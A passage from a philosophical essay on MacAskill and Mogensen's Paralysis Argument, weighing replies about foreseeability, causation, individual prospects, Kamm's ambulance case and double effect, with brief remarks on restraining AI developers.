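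If you stay at home, future deaths will still happen, but you will only be allowing them. You will also be allowing future rescues instead of bringing them about, which seems no worse. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let them. So staying at home avoids doing harm without giving up anything of equal weight. Because these distant effects greatly outnumber the ones you can foresee, you should do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

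MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and think it shows that something is wrong with the common view. A strict ban on doing harm fares even worse, because under it no benefit can outweigh the deaths.

### Ways out of paralysis

An obvious view is that nobody can be to blame for effects she couldn't foresee, and the philosopher James Lenman holds that such effects should ordinarily not concern us. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that when you drive somewhere, you can foresee that your trip may kill people, though not whom or how. If Lenman means that we may ignore any effect below some fixed probability, they ask us to imagine a button whose chance of killing one person is just below that level. If you are about to press it and learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead, surely you should think again.

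The fact that other drivers kill the future victims doesn't by itself show that you don't, since an arms dealer who supplies a dictator can't excuse himself on the ground that soldiers will fire the guns. A contributor to *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum discussion, replies that we may blame the dealer without blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible. In this narrower sense of causing, my mother's schoolteacher did not cause my birth, even if I wouldn't exist without her. That seems close to how we ordinarily think, but it doesn't settle where causing stops, and an AI company whose system kills through a long and obscure chain of events could use any vagueness to deny that it killed anyone. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that such a chain doesn't rule out killing, using the example of a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms.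 If you press its button knowing that a woman in the front row will end up dead, you have killed her.

A more promising reply is based on each person's prospects. As far as anyone can tell, your drive is as likely to help any given person in the distant future as to harm her, so nobody has a complaint beforehand. The 20% machine, by contrast, makes death much more likely for healthy people who stand to gain little.

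MacAskill and Mogensen object with Kamm's example of an ambulance designed so that it cannot brake for a pedestrian when running him over would save more patients on board. They think a town may not use this ambulance, even though everyone there might be safer on average with it. The objection is less convincing against the drive to the shop, because the designers have arranged for the ambulance to kill in a situation they can describe exactly, and the driver has arranged nothing of the kind. One could therefore forbid the ambulance without forbidding the drive.

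Others question whether staying still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you haven't merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this, but think such cases are unusual. They add that if the argument didn't require you to sit still, it would probably require something nearly as bad, such as never making plans.

Their own solution is to change what we do with our lives. The argument depends on weighing small benefits now against vast effects later, so it doesn't apply to someone who is already trying to improve the distant future, for instance by reducing the risk of extinction, because the benefits she aims for are also vast. But nearly everything she does must then serve posterity. This solution is awkward for anyone who adopted the ban to restrain AI developers, since a developer who says she is securing humanity's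 future would be among the few people allowed to act. A strict absolutist can't use it anyway, because no benefit to posterity could outweigh a forbidden killing.

Someone who keeps double effect can more easily avoid the conclusion that she should stay at home and do nothing. The distant deaths that follow from her drive are side effects, so she can weigh them against the distant rescues, but she has to count the two equally. If she thinks a proportionate reason must give extra weight to the harm she does, the unforeseeable deaths will outweigh the unforeseeable rescues, and she will again have to stay at home.
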